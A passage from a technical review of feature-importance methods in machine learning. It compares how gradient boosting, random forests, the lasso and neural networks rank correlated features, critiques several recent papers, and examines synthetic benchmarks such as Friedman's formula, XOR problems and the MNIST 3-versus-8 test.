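The Lean proof shows that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't show that real boosting satisfies them. The assumed proportion is doubtful because splitting on the first feature also uses up some of that feature's own signal, but the formula leaves the first feature's weight at 1.

The researchers compared the formula with measured ratios of split counts. They trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 artificial examples, with ten features in two correlated groups of five, and repeated this with 30 seeds.

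| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| One-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula's predictions are far too large at high correlations. A correction is reasonable for one-split trees, because a single split only divides a feature into high and low values, which captures at most 2/π, or 64 percent, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing r² with 0.64·r² lowers the prediction at r = 0.9 to about 2.1, close to the measured 1.99. The correction doesn't make the formula accurate for deeper trees. At depth 3, the ratio hardly rises with correlation. At depth 10, it is already 2.23 when r is 0.3, so most of the inequality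 at that depth must have another cause.

The researchers recommend depth 3 because its ratios are the lowest. Scores are more equal at that depth, but the ranking can still be unstable, because a feature that leads by 30 percent in one run can trail by 30 percent in the next.

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give better evidence that boosting favours an early choice. They built groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of its group's importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

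Another comparison by Caraker and colleagues is less convincing. At r = 0.9, a boosted model with about 15,000 trees had an average Spearman correlation of 0.938 between runs, against 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. They attribute the difference to the longer sequence of trees. But the gap was nearly as large when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), and the larger model also predicted worse.

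The lasso is a linear model whose training penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest at any correlation above zero, which makes the ratio infinite. The researchers didn't test this, and as a general rule it is wrong. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and training minimises

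½·(mean squared error) + 0.19·(|b₁| + |b₂|).

With unlimited data, the only solution is b₁ = b₂ = 0.9, so the lasso keeps both features and scores them equally. It drops X₂ if only X₁ affects the target. If the two features are exact copies, every way of dividing a positive coefficient between them gives the same value of the lasso objective, so the split depends on the fitting procedure. If they are close substitutes and the sample is small, noise can push one coefficient to zero.

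In a random forest, the splits chosen in one tree don't affect the next tree. Suppose each of 100 trees splits once, choosing at random between two equally good features. A typical result is 55 splits to 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it is 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The relative gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of trees, whereas boosting with fixed tie-breaking gave one feature all the gain in the seven-segment example. However many trees are added, one feature still comes out slightly ahead in nearly every forest, and if the two are truly equal, each is equally likely to lead.

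Caraker and colleagues found that, in their artificial data with r = 0.9, the forests' feature rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.978 between runs, but the average overlap of the top fives was only 0.375. They attribute this to the forests' larger prediction errors. Near-ties among the leading features could produce the same pattern, since swaps near the top of a list of 50 barely affect the overall correlation.

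For neural networks there is no general formula, because the result depends on the architecture and the random starting weights. On the breast cancer data, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports reversal rates above 10 percent for 87 percent of feature pairs across 20 networks, compared with 37 percent for XGBoost. The researchers had to approximate SHAP for the networks, so they checked how much of the instability was calculation noise. When they recomputed one network's scores 20 times with different background data, only 11 percent of pairs had reversal rates above 10 percent. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

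### A survey of 77 datasets

The researchers estimated how common such reversals are using 77 public datasets from a standard benchmark collection and the scikit-learn library. On each dataset they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, with each tree using a random 80 percent of the rows and columns. They computed SHAP importance on a fixed set of examples and checked every pair of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models ranked its features in the opposite order from the majority, and a dataset as unstable if it had at least one such pair.

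| Features in the dataset | Datasets | With an unstable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

*The Attribution Impossibility* calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound. A pair whose order reverses in 10 percent of all possible runs would reach the threshold of 3 in 20 only 32 percent of the time, so the survey misses many borderline cases. But it also produces false alarms, because a pair that reverses in only 5 percent of runs still reaches the threshold 7.5 percent of the time. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, it would have about a 90 percent chance of counting as unstable. Wide datasets have many pairs, which may explain much of the jump from 35 to 93 percent.

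The survey also counts a swap between the two least important features the same as a swap at the top. Because it checked only correlated pairs, it can't show how much more often they reverse than uncorrelated pairs do. It is good evidence that retraining commonly changes some part of a ranking, but not that the list of top features is unreliable in 68 percent of datasets.

The survey would have found no reversals with XGBoost's defaults, which leave out this sampling of rows and columns. The researchers confirmed that 50 models with different seeds then give identical rankings. This stability is superficial, because when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the breast cancer data, 45 of the 435 pairs had reversal rates above 10 percent.

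### Reporting ties or averaging over models

An analyst can give up a complete ranking and leave unstable pairs unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes training several models, dividing the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error, and reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96. With more models, this test detects smaller differences, so a feature can lead significantly on average without leading in nearly every model.

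Ranking two features with similar average scores can require many models. For largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data, the average SHAP scores were 0.940 and 0.901, and the difference was only about 0.15 of its standard deviation across models. By the researchers' formula, they would need to average about 120 models to get the order right 95 percent of the time. They report that the order stopped reversing once they averaged 50 models, but they had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same models and the order could not change.

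Caraker and colleagues developed a more elaborate averaging procedure called DASH. It trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, discards those that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their SHAP values. On the breast cancer data, the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs was 0.376 for a single tuned model, 0.862 for an average over 30 seeds, and 0.925 for DASH. An ordinary random forest reached 0.922. On artificial linear data, averaging over seeds worked as well as DASH.

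Averaging scores across models reduces the variation from random training, but not from the data sample. In an experiment that varied both, the choice of model accounted for 41 percent of the variance in a single model's scores. After averaging, it accounted for 16 percent and the data sample for 74 percent, so a new sample could still reorder the features.

The averaged models must also differ from one another. The sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* changes only XGBoost's seed and leaves row and column sampling at their defaults. According to the researchers' own finding, this would average 25 copies of the same model.

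An analyst can report how much a feature's importance varies across models instead of an average. Ewald and colleagues describe methods that compute the importance for every model in a Rashomon set and report the range. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports a whole distribution. In the example with two identical temperature columns, the models are a·X₁ + (1 − a)·X₂, with a between 0 and 1. If temperature has a variance of 1, shuffling X₁ raises the mean squared error by 2a². The importance of X₁ therefore ranges from 0 to 2, which correctly shows that the data don't settle how much a model must use X₁.

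### Combining the models before scoring

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* recommends averaging the models' predictions first and then scoring the combined model. Its argument concerns scores based on prediction error, such as the loss of accuracy when an analyst removes a feature and retrains. A score of this kind is wrong partly because the model predicts worse than the best possible predictor. Averaging the scores of ten mediocre models keeps that bias, whereas averaging their predictions gives a better model and reduces it. For the removal score with squared error, apart from sampling noise,

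error after combining = error after averaging scores × (c + (1 − c)/B),

where B is the number of models and c is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and c = 0.5, the factor is 0.55.

The experiments support this for the removal score and for SAGE, a Shapley method that divides up a model's predictive performance. Combining first gave more accurate scores and more stable rankings. It also found known breast cancer genes sooner in a test that mixed 10 of them with 40 genes whose values the researchers had shuffled. Combining first made almost no difference for permutation importance.

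Caraker and colleagues tested a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, each correcting the ones before it. They say that their results challenge the advice to explain one ensemble, but that advice concerns ensembles of separately trained models, so the results don't apply to it.

SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging two models' predictions also averages their signed SHAP values, provided the background data and output scale are the same. DASH averages signed values before taking absolute values, so it gives the same ranking as the combined model that averages the predictions. The simpler method in *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values first, which can give a different ranking. For example, if a feature contributes +1 in one model and −1 in another, its score is 1 under that method but 0 in the combined model.

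With permutation importance, strong correlation between features can make the two approaches disagree even when every model predicts perfectly. Suppose Y = X + 0.6·Z, where X and Z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dataset contains two identical copies of X, called X₁ and X₂. One model uses X₁ and Z, and the other uses X₂ and Z. Each feature's score is the increase in mean squared error after shuffling that feature.

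| Feature | Model using X₁ | Model using X₂ | Average of the scores | Score of the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Averaging the scores puts Z last, and combining the models puts it first. Prediction error can't be used to choose between these rankings, because all the models predict Y exactly. The analysis in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* excludes this case by assuming that every combination of feature values can occur, and the paper's three main artificial datasets had correlations of at most 0.3. Its advice is therefore best supported for error-based scores of imperfect models with moderately correlated features.

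Combining models also doesn't remove the Rashomon effect entirely, because many different ensembles may fit the data equally well, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out. An average over boosted models can still differ from an average over neural networks. But comparing these averages is more informative than comparing two single models, because less of the difference comes from randomness in training.

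### Scoring groups, and what this means for pixels

In the example with X and Z, shuffling X₁ and X₂ together raises the error by 2 in every model. Scoring the two copies as a group removes the disagreement and puts X clearly above Z. The analyst no longer learns which copy a particular model uses, but retraining could change which one it uses.

Adding up the average absolute SHAP values of a group's features can overstate the group's importance, because contributions of +2 and −1 to the same prediction add up to 3 in absolute size but move the prediction by only 1. It is safer to add the signed values for each prediction first and then average the absolute values of the totals. The groups can also be ambiguous, because feature A may correlate strongly with B, and B with C, while A and C correlate only weakly.

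Images have this problem throughout because a pen stroke or an edge usually covers several neighbouring pixels. *The Attribution Impossibility* trained boosted models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s on an 8-by-8 grid and found that 572 of the 2,016 pixel pairs were unstable. Many of those pairs probably involve pixels that hardly matter, but the exact order is unreliable even among useful pixels.

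Two importance maps can mark the same stroke and share none of their top pixels. If one model gives a pixel a score of 10 and another gives that pixel and its neighbour 5 each, the total for the region is 10 in both maps. Comparing totals for small blocks of pixels would show the agreement. For the same reason, a sparse map, like the one boosting produces for 3s and 8s, doesn't show that the unmarked pixels are uninformative.

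However, blocks don't capture every substitute. The two left-hand strokes of an 8 are in different parts of the image but tend to appear together. Grouping pixels by measured correlation can catch such pairs.

The same pixel may show an eye in one ordinary photograph and a wall in the next. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* excludes images from its experiments for this reason, arguing that importance over a whole population requires features with a consistent meaning. Small digits that fill the same grid come closer to this, because a given pixel usually falls on the same part of the digit.

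## Tests on data built so that the relevant features are known

In problems built from a chosen formula, researchers know before training which features are relevant and which are not.

### Three standard problems

D'Agostino and colleagues tested their kernel network on three such problems, each with ten features. In the first, the features of one class are independent and standard normal. The other class differs only in that the squares of its first four features must add up to between 9 and 16, so its examples lie in a four-dimensional shell. About 6 percent of the first class also falls in the shell, which limits the best possible accuracy to 97 percent. Each of the four features is slightly informative alone, because its variance is 2.75 in the shell class and 1 in the other.

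The second problem, known as a three-way XOR, extends the two-coin puzzle to three features. Each example starts at a corner of a cube, where three features are each 1 or −1. Opposite corners belong to the same class, so there are four classes. Noise with a variance of 0.5 then shifts the examples away from the corners. The other seven features are irrelevant. Without the noise, knowing one relevant feature would not help predict the class, knowing two would narrow it down to two classes, and knowing all three would determine it. With the noise, the best possible accuracy is 78 percent, and guessing gives 25 percent.

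The third problem, from the statistician Jerome Friedman, has a numerical target. Its features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only the first five matter:

y = 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅ + noise.

In the first two problems, the relevant features play identical roles, so a correct ranking would tie them and rank the other features below them. Only Friedman's formula gives the relevant features different roles.

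### Accuracy and ranking quality at different sample sizes

D'Agostino and colleagues generated 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and used five-fold cross-validation, training each model on four fifths of them. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the first two problems and the typical prediction error for Friedman's, where lower is better. "DFS" is the later algorithm of that name, "selector" is Wojtas and Chen's two-network method, and the kernel network's figure is the better result from its two versions.

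| Problem | Examples | Kernel network | Forest | XGBoost | DFS | Selector | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 100 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 97 |
| Shell | 500 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 97 |
| Shell | 1,000 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 97 |
| XOR | 100 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 78 |
| XOR | 500 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 78 |
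| XOR | 1,000 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 78 |
| Friedman | 100 | 0.570 | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.447 | – | 0.20 |
| Friedman | 500 | 0.255 | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.289 | – | 0.20 |
| Friedman | 1,000 | 0.221 | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.240 | – | 0.20 |

The errors for Friedman's problem appear to be measured in standard deviations of the target, because in the original units the noise alone would cause an error of 1. On that scale, the kernel network came close to the best possible error with 1,000 examples, but no model came close on the XOR problem.

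D'Agostino and colleagues judged the rankings by eye from bar charts of the scores. With 100 examples of the shell problem, only XGBoost and the selector method identified the four relevant features, and the kernel network's scores were meaningless. With 500 or more, the kernel network's ranking and accuracy both improved, and its precision matrix had about four large eigenvalues, matching the number of relevant features.

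Good predictions didn't guarantee a good ranking. DFS had the second-highest accuracy on the shell problem with 500 examples, but its scores barely separated the relevant features from the others. On the XOR problem with 1,000 examples, the forest was within a percentage point of the best accuracy but didn't clearly separate the relevant features either. The selector method and the kernel network gave the two clearest rankings, even though the selector method had the lowest accuracy. This can happen because a model can give irrelevant features a little weight without losing much accuracy, and a search over groups of features can find the right group even if its final predictor is weak.

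With 100 examples from Friedman's problem, every model seemed to find the five relevant features. With more examples, only DFS also assigned importance to the irrelevant features. D'Agostino and colleagues include the selector method in this comparison but do not report its prediction errors, so its result is hard to assess.

Wojtas and Chen had already tried ten methods on the shell and XOR problems in 2020, using 512 training examples. Their third problem had a different formula, with features from the standard normal distribution:

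Y = −2·sin(2X₀) + max(X₁, 0) + X₂ + exp(−X₃) + noise.

They counted a method as passing a problem if all the relevant features appeared in its top five in each of five cross-validation runs. Their own selector method and the random forest passed on all three problems. On the shell problem, only the lasso failed. The lasso is linear, and the two classes have the same average in every feature, so there is no linear effect to find. On the XOR problem, the averaged input gradient, the lasso and two other methods failed.

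The forest therefore passed Wojtas and Chen's XOR test with 512 examples but did poorly in D'Agostino and colleagues' test with 500. Much of the difference probably comes from the criteria. A method passes the XOR test if its top five features include all three relevant ones, so it can pass even if it ranks an irrelevant feature first. A random ranking would still pass only 8 percent of the time.

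### Knowing the relevant features doesn't fix their order

The correct order of the features in Friedman's formula depends on how importance is defined, as the last three terms show. The slope in x₃ is 40·(x₃ − 0.5), which runs from −20 to 20. Its average size is 10 and its average square is 1,600/12 = 133. The slopes in x₄ and x₅ are always 10 and 5. Feature x₃ therefore ties with x₄ by average slope size and ranks above it by average squared slope. But x₃ contributes only 400·(1/80 − 1/144) = 2.2 to the variance of the target, because its term falls and then rises again, while x₄ contributes 100/12 = 8.3.

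The first two features act through one joint term with a variance of 11.2. They play identical roles in it, so the table lists half of that variance for each.

| Definition of importance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to variance | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean absolute slope | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Mean squared slope | 152 | 152 | 133 | 100 | 25 |

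Feature x₄ ranks first by variance, with almost four times the score of x₃. The first four features tie exactly by mean absolute slope. Features x₁ and x₂ lead by mean squared slope, and x₄ is fourth. All three rankings correctly describe the same formula. Impurity importance in shallow trees roughly follows the variances and the AGOP follows the squared slopes, so a forest and a neural network could both learn the formula perfectly and still rank different features first.

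This may explain a result that surprised D'Agostino and colleagues. With 100 examples, the kernel network ranked x₄ as the most important feature, as the other models did, but with 500 and 1,000 it didn't. At 100 examples its output varied in only one direction, which suggests a nearly straight-line fit. In such a fit x₄ has the steepest slope, 10 compared with 6.7 for x₁ and x₂. With more data the network learned the curved terms, which are steeper in places, and its importance score depends on how quickly the output can change. The network had the lowest prediction error at 500 and 1,000 examples, so its different ranking doesn't mean it learned the formula badly.

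Wojtas and Chen's formula has the same ambiguity. Its exponential term has more variance than its sine term (4.7 against 2.0), but the sine term has the larger mean squared slope (8.0 against 7.4).

For some rules, the order of feature importance is undisputed. In another example from D'Agostino and colleagues, two overlapping classes have averages of (1, 1) and (2.8, 2.8) and share the covariance matrix [[0.81, 0.72], [0.72, 0.66]]. The ideal rule for telling them apart gives the features weights of −6.7 and 10. The second weight is larger even after adjusting for the features' different spreads, and the kernel network ranked the second feature first.

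A benchmark that measures only how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant features avoids the problem of order, but it can miss differences between methods. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* repeated its tests with TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which is a network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. On Friedman's problem and two others, with 20 features and 512 examples, both ways of combining ten models separated the relevant features almost perfectly, but the sizes of the scores were substantially more accurate when the predictions were combined before scoring.

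### Finding relevant features among many decoys

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, compared 20 methods on data with 1,000 examples and up to 2,048 features, nearly all of them random decoys. In the ring problem, an example is positive if two features place it on a ring inside a square. In the XOR problem, it is positive if they place it in the upper left or lower right quarter of the square. In a third problem, an example is positive if it meets either a ring condition on two features or an XOR condition on two others.

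The table shows the percentage of the relevant features that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the different numbers of decoys. A random ranking would score about 18 percent on the first two problems and 20 percent on the third.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring or XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, impurity importance | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 |
| Forest, TreeSHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 |
| Neural network, absolute slopes | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 |
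| Neural network, Shapley values | 23.5 | 52.3 | 35.4 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 |
| mRMR | 100 | 12.5 | 81.7 |

LassoNet is a neural network that selects features during training. The last method, mRMR, uses no predictive model. It selects features that each carry information about the target and overlap little with one another, so it can't find an XOR pair, where neither feature carries information alone.

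Trees have a related difficulty with XOR. A tree needs only three splits to represent it, but the first split, on either relevant feature, leaves both halves of the data as mixed as before. A method that picks the best-looking split at each node therefore can't distinguish this split from one on a decoy. On the ring, a split on either relevant feature makes the groups purer immediately.

The forest reached 88.8 percent on the combined problem, even though half of the relevant features come from an XOR, because of how the XOR was defined. To keep the classes balanced, Passemiers and colleagues counted the XOR condition as met only when (x₂ − 0.5)·(0.5 − x₃) was at least 0.0337. An example with x₂ near 0.5 can't reach that value, whereas one with x₂ at the edge of the square reaches it 43 percent of the time. This makes each feature informative by itself, so a forest can detect it. A small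 change to a test problem can therefore greatly change which model family looks best.

With more than 32 features, every model except the forest predicted the ring classes little better than chance. Importance scores can't recover a rule the network hasn't learned, even if they describe the network accurately, so the neural network's poor results on the ring also don't show that slopes or Shapley values misdescribe networks. The network had only 16 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, and a larger or better-tuned one might have done better.

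In a fifth dataset, seven features caused the target, directly or through other features, and many more were only correlated with it. TreeSHAP placed 28.6 percent of the seven causes in its top seven, compared with 21.4 percent for the forest's impurity importance and 14.3 percent for the network's absolute slopes. None of the 20 methods separated causes from correlates well.

Forests don't always rank features most accurately when effects can be detected by looking at one feature at a time. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020) built data in which 30 of 100 features were relevant, and 20 of those 30 had interactions as well as separate effects. They trained a neural network and scored its features with their own method, RATE, which measures how much the estimated effects of the other features would change if one feature's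 effect were zero. They also trained a forest and a boosted ensemble to imitate the network, and computed impurity importance from each model.

With 10,000 examples and a numerical target, the boosted ensemble ranked a random relevant feature above a random irrelevant one 94 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for RATE and 68 percent for the forest. With two classes and 3,000 examples, all three scored 53 percent, barely above chance, because the network had learned little. With 30,000 examples, the forest reached 69 percent and the other two reached about 90.

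### Known scores for the data and for the model

Some benchmarks specify each feature's correct score as well as which features are relevant. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) built 24 datasets with two features each. In half of them the target is an XOR of the two features, and in the other half it depends only on X₁. On a noiseless XOR of uncorrelated features, where each feature should score 0.5, a single decision tree classified the data perfectly and gave the features scores of 0.44 and 0.56. A forest was 85 percent accurate and gave them scores of 0.69 and 0.31.

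When only X₁ mattered and the labels had no noise, the single tree assigned all the importance to X₁ at every correlation. The forest gave X₂ a score of 0.16 when the two features were uncorrelated, 0.39 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.51 when they were identical. The benchmark sets the correct importance of X₂ equal to its correlation with X₁. The tree's score of zero for a correlated X₂ is therefore wrong by the benchmark, but it would be correct if importance meant what X₂ adds to X₁.

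A "known" answer can also be wrong. In some of these datasets, half of the labels are flipped at random, which makes the target random and both features useless for predicting it. The benchmark's formula still gives each feature in the XOR an importance of 0.25. The forest gave them 0.57 and 0.43 at 50 percent accuracy. Its scores always add up to 1, so they can't show that neither feature matters. Checking accuracy before reading a ranking would reveal the problem.

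*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested importance scores for single predictions. Each of three tasks had 5,000 examples, three classes and 20 features, of which five or six mattered. The new method, also called AGOP-IxG, starts with each feature's value times the network's slope for that feature and uses the AGOP to suppress directions in which the output rarely changes. The table shows the share of importance each method gave to the irrelevant features.

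| Method | Linear rule | Curved rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Value times slope | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Equal scores for all features | 75% | 75% | 70% |

AGOP-IxG came closest to the rule that generated the data, but it may not describe the network best. The network classified every training example correctly, including those with noisy labels, so it had memorised noise. It may have used the useless features to do this, in which case the larger share of importance that SHAP gives them could accurately reflect the model.

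Katakam's definition of the correct score also favours AGOP-IxG. For the nonlinear tasks, the correct score is each feature's value times the slope of the true rule. For a term x², this gives 2x², while SHAP gives x² minus its average. If the feature is standardised and x = 1, the correct score is 2 and the SHAP score is 0.

Researchers can know what a model does by setting its weights by hand instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each carry out one known operation, such as a weighted sum or a rule in which one feature cancels another. Nearly every method was accurate on the weighted sum. On the cancelling rule, methods based on slopes did worse (average squared error of 0.175) than one that estimates Shapley values by sampling (0.055), because a cancelled feature leaves part of the network with a slope of zero. KernelSHAP, which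 estimates Shapley values in a different way, had an error of 0.470. Methods can therefore disagree partly because they approximate the same score differently.

The hand-built networks also exposed a software fault. On one network, the DeepLIFT method as implemented in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9, which fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected a normalisation step. With a trained network, it would have been harder to tell whether the method, the software or the network was at fault.

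### Planting an answer in real data

Researchers can also alter real data so that part of the answer is known. Gisette, a dataset for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, was made for a 2003 feature-selection competition. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gisette* (2008), its creators sampled pixels from the upper middle of the images, where the two digits differ, and multiplied some of them together to make more features. They then added useless features, called probes, and shuffled the columns. The repository lists 2,500 real features and 2,500 probes, but *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that 30 percent of the 5,000 features were probes.

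Probes don't provide a correct order for the real features. The competition's organisers also concluded that a classifier can do well without eliminating meaningless features. Across the five datasets, the winning entry used 80.3 percent of the features on average, and 47.8 percent of those it used were probes. Its error rate was 6.8 percent. Another entry from one of the same researchers used only 4.7 percent of the features, and 2.9 percent of those it used were probes. Its error rate was 8.2 percent.

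Madelon, an artificial dataset from the same competition, has five informative features, 15 linear combinations of those five, and 480 probes (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2008). A correct ranking could put all 20 informative features at the top, or only five that determine the other 15, depending on whether redundant features should count.

Probes are a harder test when they closely resemble the real features. According to a description on DataHub, the GINA dataset pairs random handwritten digits to make two-digit numbers, which a model must sort into odd and even. The tens digit is irrelevant, but its pixels form the same kinds of strokes and have the same correlations between neighbours as those of the units digit, so a method can't reject them as random noise.

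Planting a useful feature is riskier than planting a useless one, because the model may ignore the useful feature. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had one shape in the centre and another near the edge, and either shape was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the shapes near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. An importance map that left out the central shapes would have been correct for this network, but would have scored lower on a benchmark that counted both shapes as the answer.

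*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) avoids this by making the original image useless for predicting the label. For a two-class dataset, it keeps each label with probability *r* and flips it otherwise. It then changes a small region of each image according to the new label, for instance by adding a mark to the images in one class. A model that ignores this planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are unrelated to the original images.

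If a model then classifies far more than half of the test images correctly, it must be using the planted region. On 1,000 test images, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so even 60 percent would be strong evidence. An importance map that misses the region is wrong about such a model. But the test doesn't prove that every score outside the region is an error, because a network may also have memorised details of its training images.

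Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of network on images built by placing shapes or dinosaurs in front of textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, only the object could identify the class. On these balanced images, about 95 percent of the importance fell inside the object for a convolutional network, which builds up its view of an image from small neighbourhoods. The share was about 70 percent for a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image from the start. When particular objects usually appeared on particular backgrounds, both networks' shares fell to between 49 and 58 percent. The importance scores responded correctly to this change in the data, but it isn't clear whether the network or the scoring method caused the transformer's lower share on the balanced images.

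### What carries over to unaltered data

No model family did best on all of these problems, so the results don't support using one family's ranking for every dataset. Katakam also found that success on built data didn't carry over to real data. He replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages and retrained the network, since removing more important features should reduce accuracy more. AGOP-IxG, the best method on most of the built data, came last of five on income records and third on credit card records, though the spread among methods was only about 2 percent.

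The reasons methods fail on these tests generalize better than the order of the methods. A tree that chooses one split at a time will have trouble with any pair of features that matter only together, and a linear model will miss any effect that is the same in both directions. But pure XORs may be rare in practice. Passemiers and colleagues expect real features to be informative on their own more often than those in their artificial data, which would make forests more reliable than the XOR results suggest.

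A bigger gap is that neither test shows how a method divides credit among correlated features. The irrelevant features in the three standard problems are independent of the relevant ones, and a planted mark has no natural substitutes elsewhere in the image. *Local MDI+* (2025) comes closer to real conditions by running simulations on 12 public datasets, with a known rule deciding which features matter. Such simulations can keep the real correlations between features while replacing the unknown target with one that researchers understand.

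Newer models need the same checks. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) compares a forest's impurity importance with a foundation model's attention scores, which measure how strongly the model weights each feature internally. The data contain a few relevant features among many useless ones, and the paper counts how many of the relevant ones each method recovers. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a simulation study devoted to foundation models.

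An analyst can run a similar test before trusting a ranking by keeping their own features and sample size, generating a target from a few chosen columns, and checking whether the method finds those columns. For a customer dataset with 40 columns and 800 rows, for instance, they might make the target depend on age and on the product of income and debt. If the method misses the product, its low score for income in the real ranking is weak evidence that income doesn't matter.

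## Telling handwritten 3s from 8s as a test of importance maps

Handwritten 3s and 8s provide a rough ground truth without anyone having to add an artificial signal. Averaging each pixel's brightness over all the 3s gives a blurred, bright 3 on a dark background. Doing the same for the 8s and subtracting one average from the other shows where the classes differ. Both digits have curves on the right and strokes at the top, middle and bottom, so those areas largely cancel. The main differences are on the left, where an 8 has two short strokes that close its loops and a 3 has gaps.

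An importance map shows a model's ranking as a picture, with each pixel coloured by its score. In the test, researchers compare this map with the average images and ask whether the important pixels lie where the averages differ. For pixel j, the class-average difference is

D_j = (average brightness of j in the 8s) − (average brightness of j in the 3s),

and a good map should have high scores where |D_j| is large. The absolute value is needed because a dark pixel can be evidence too. A gap on the left is what identifies a 3.

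Researchers use images to check feature selection because most datasets can't be checked by eye. *Deep Feature Selection Using a Novel Complementary Feature Mask* (Liao, Rivoir and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best set of features is usually unknown and that trying every set is infeasible, whereas anyone can look at selected pixels. The paper's maps covered all ten digits and favoured the centre of the image, where the digits are. But ten digits differ almost everywhere, so a viewer can check little beyond whether the maps favour the centre. Two similar digits, such as 3 and 8, allow a more specific prediction about which pixels should matter.

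### Finding the deciding strokes in single images

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) used 3s and 8s to test importance scores that change from image to image. Their method, L2X, trains one network to pick a fixed number of patches from an image and another to reproduce a model's prediction from those patches alone. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They applied L2X to a small convolutional network that classified 99.7 percent of 1,984 test images correctly.

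The researchers who tested L2X divided each image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and had L2X pick four, which kept 64 of the 784 pixels. After they blacked out the rest, the model's prediction matched its prediction for the full image 95.8 percent of the time. They also showed ten randomly chosen digits with the selected patches marked, and judged that L2X had captured most of the informative patches, especially those that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

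Researchers still use the test. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, compared five methods on the same two digits. Their own method trains two networks together. The first gives each pixel a number m between 0 and 1, and the method then replaces the pixel's brightness x with

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x̂ is the brightness at the same position in a randomly drawn training image. The second network predicts the digit from these mixed pixels. A penalty on the sum of the m values pushes the first network to preserve as little of the image as possible, so a high m marks a pixel that the prediction needs.

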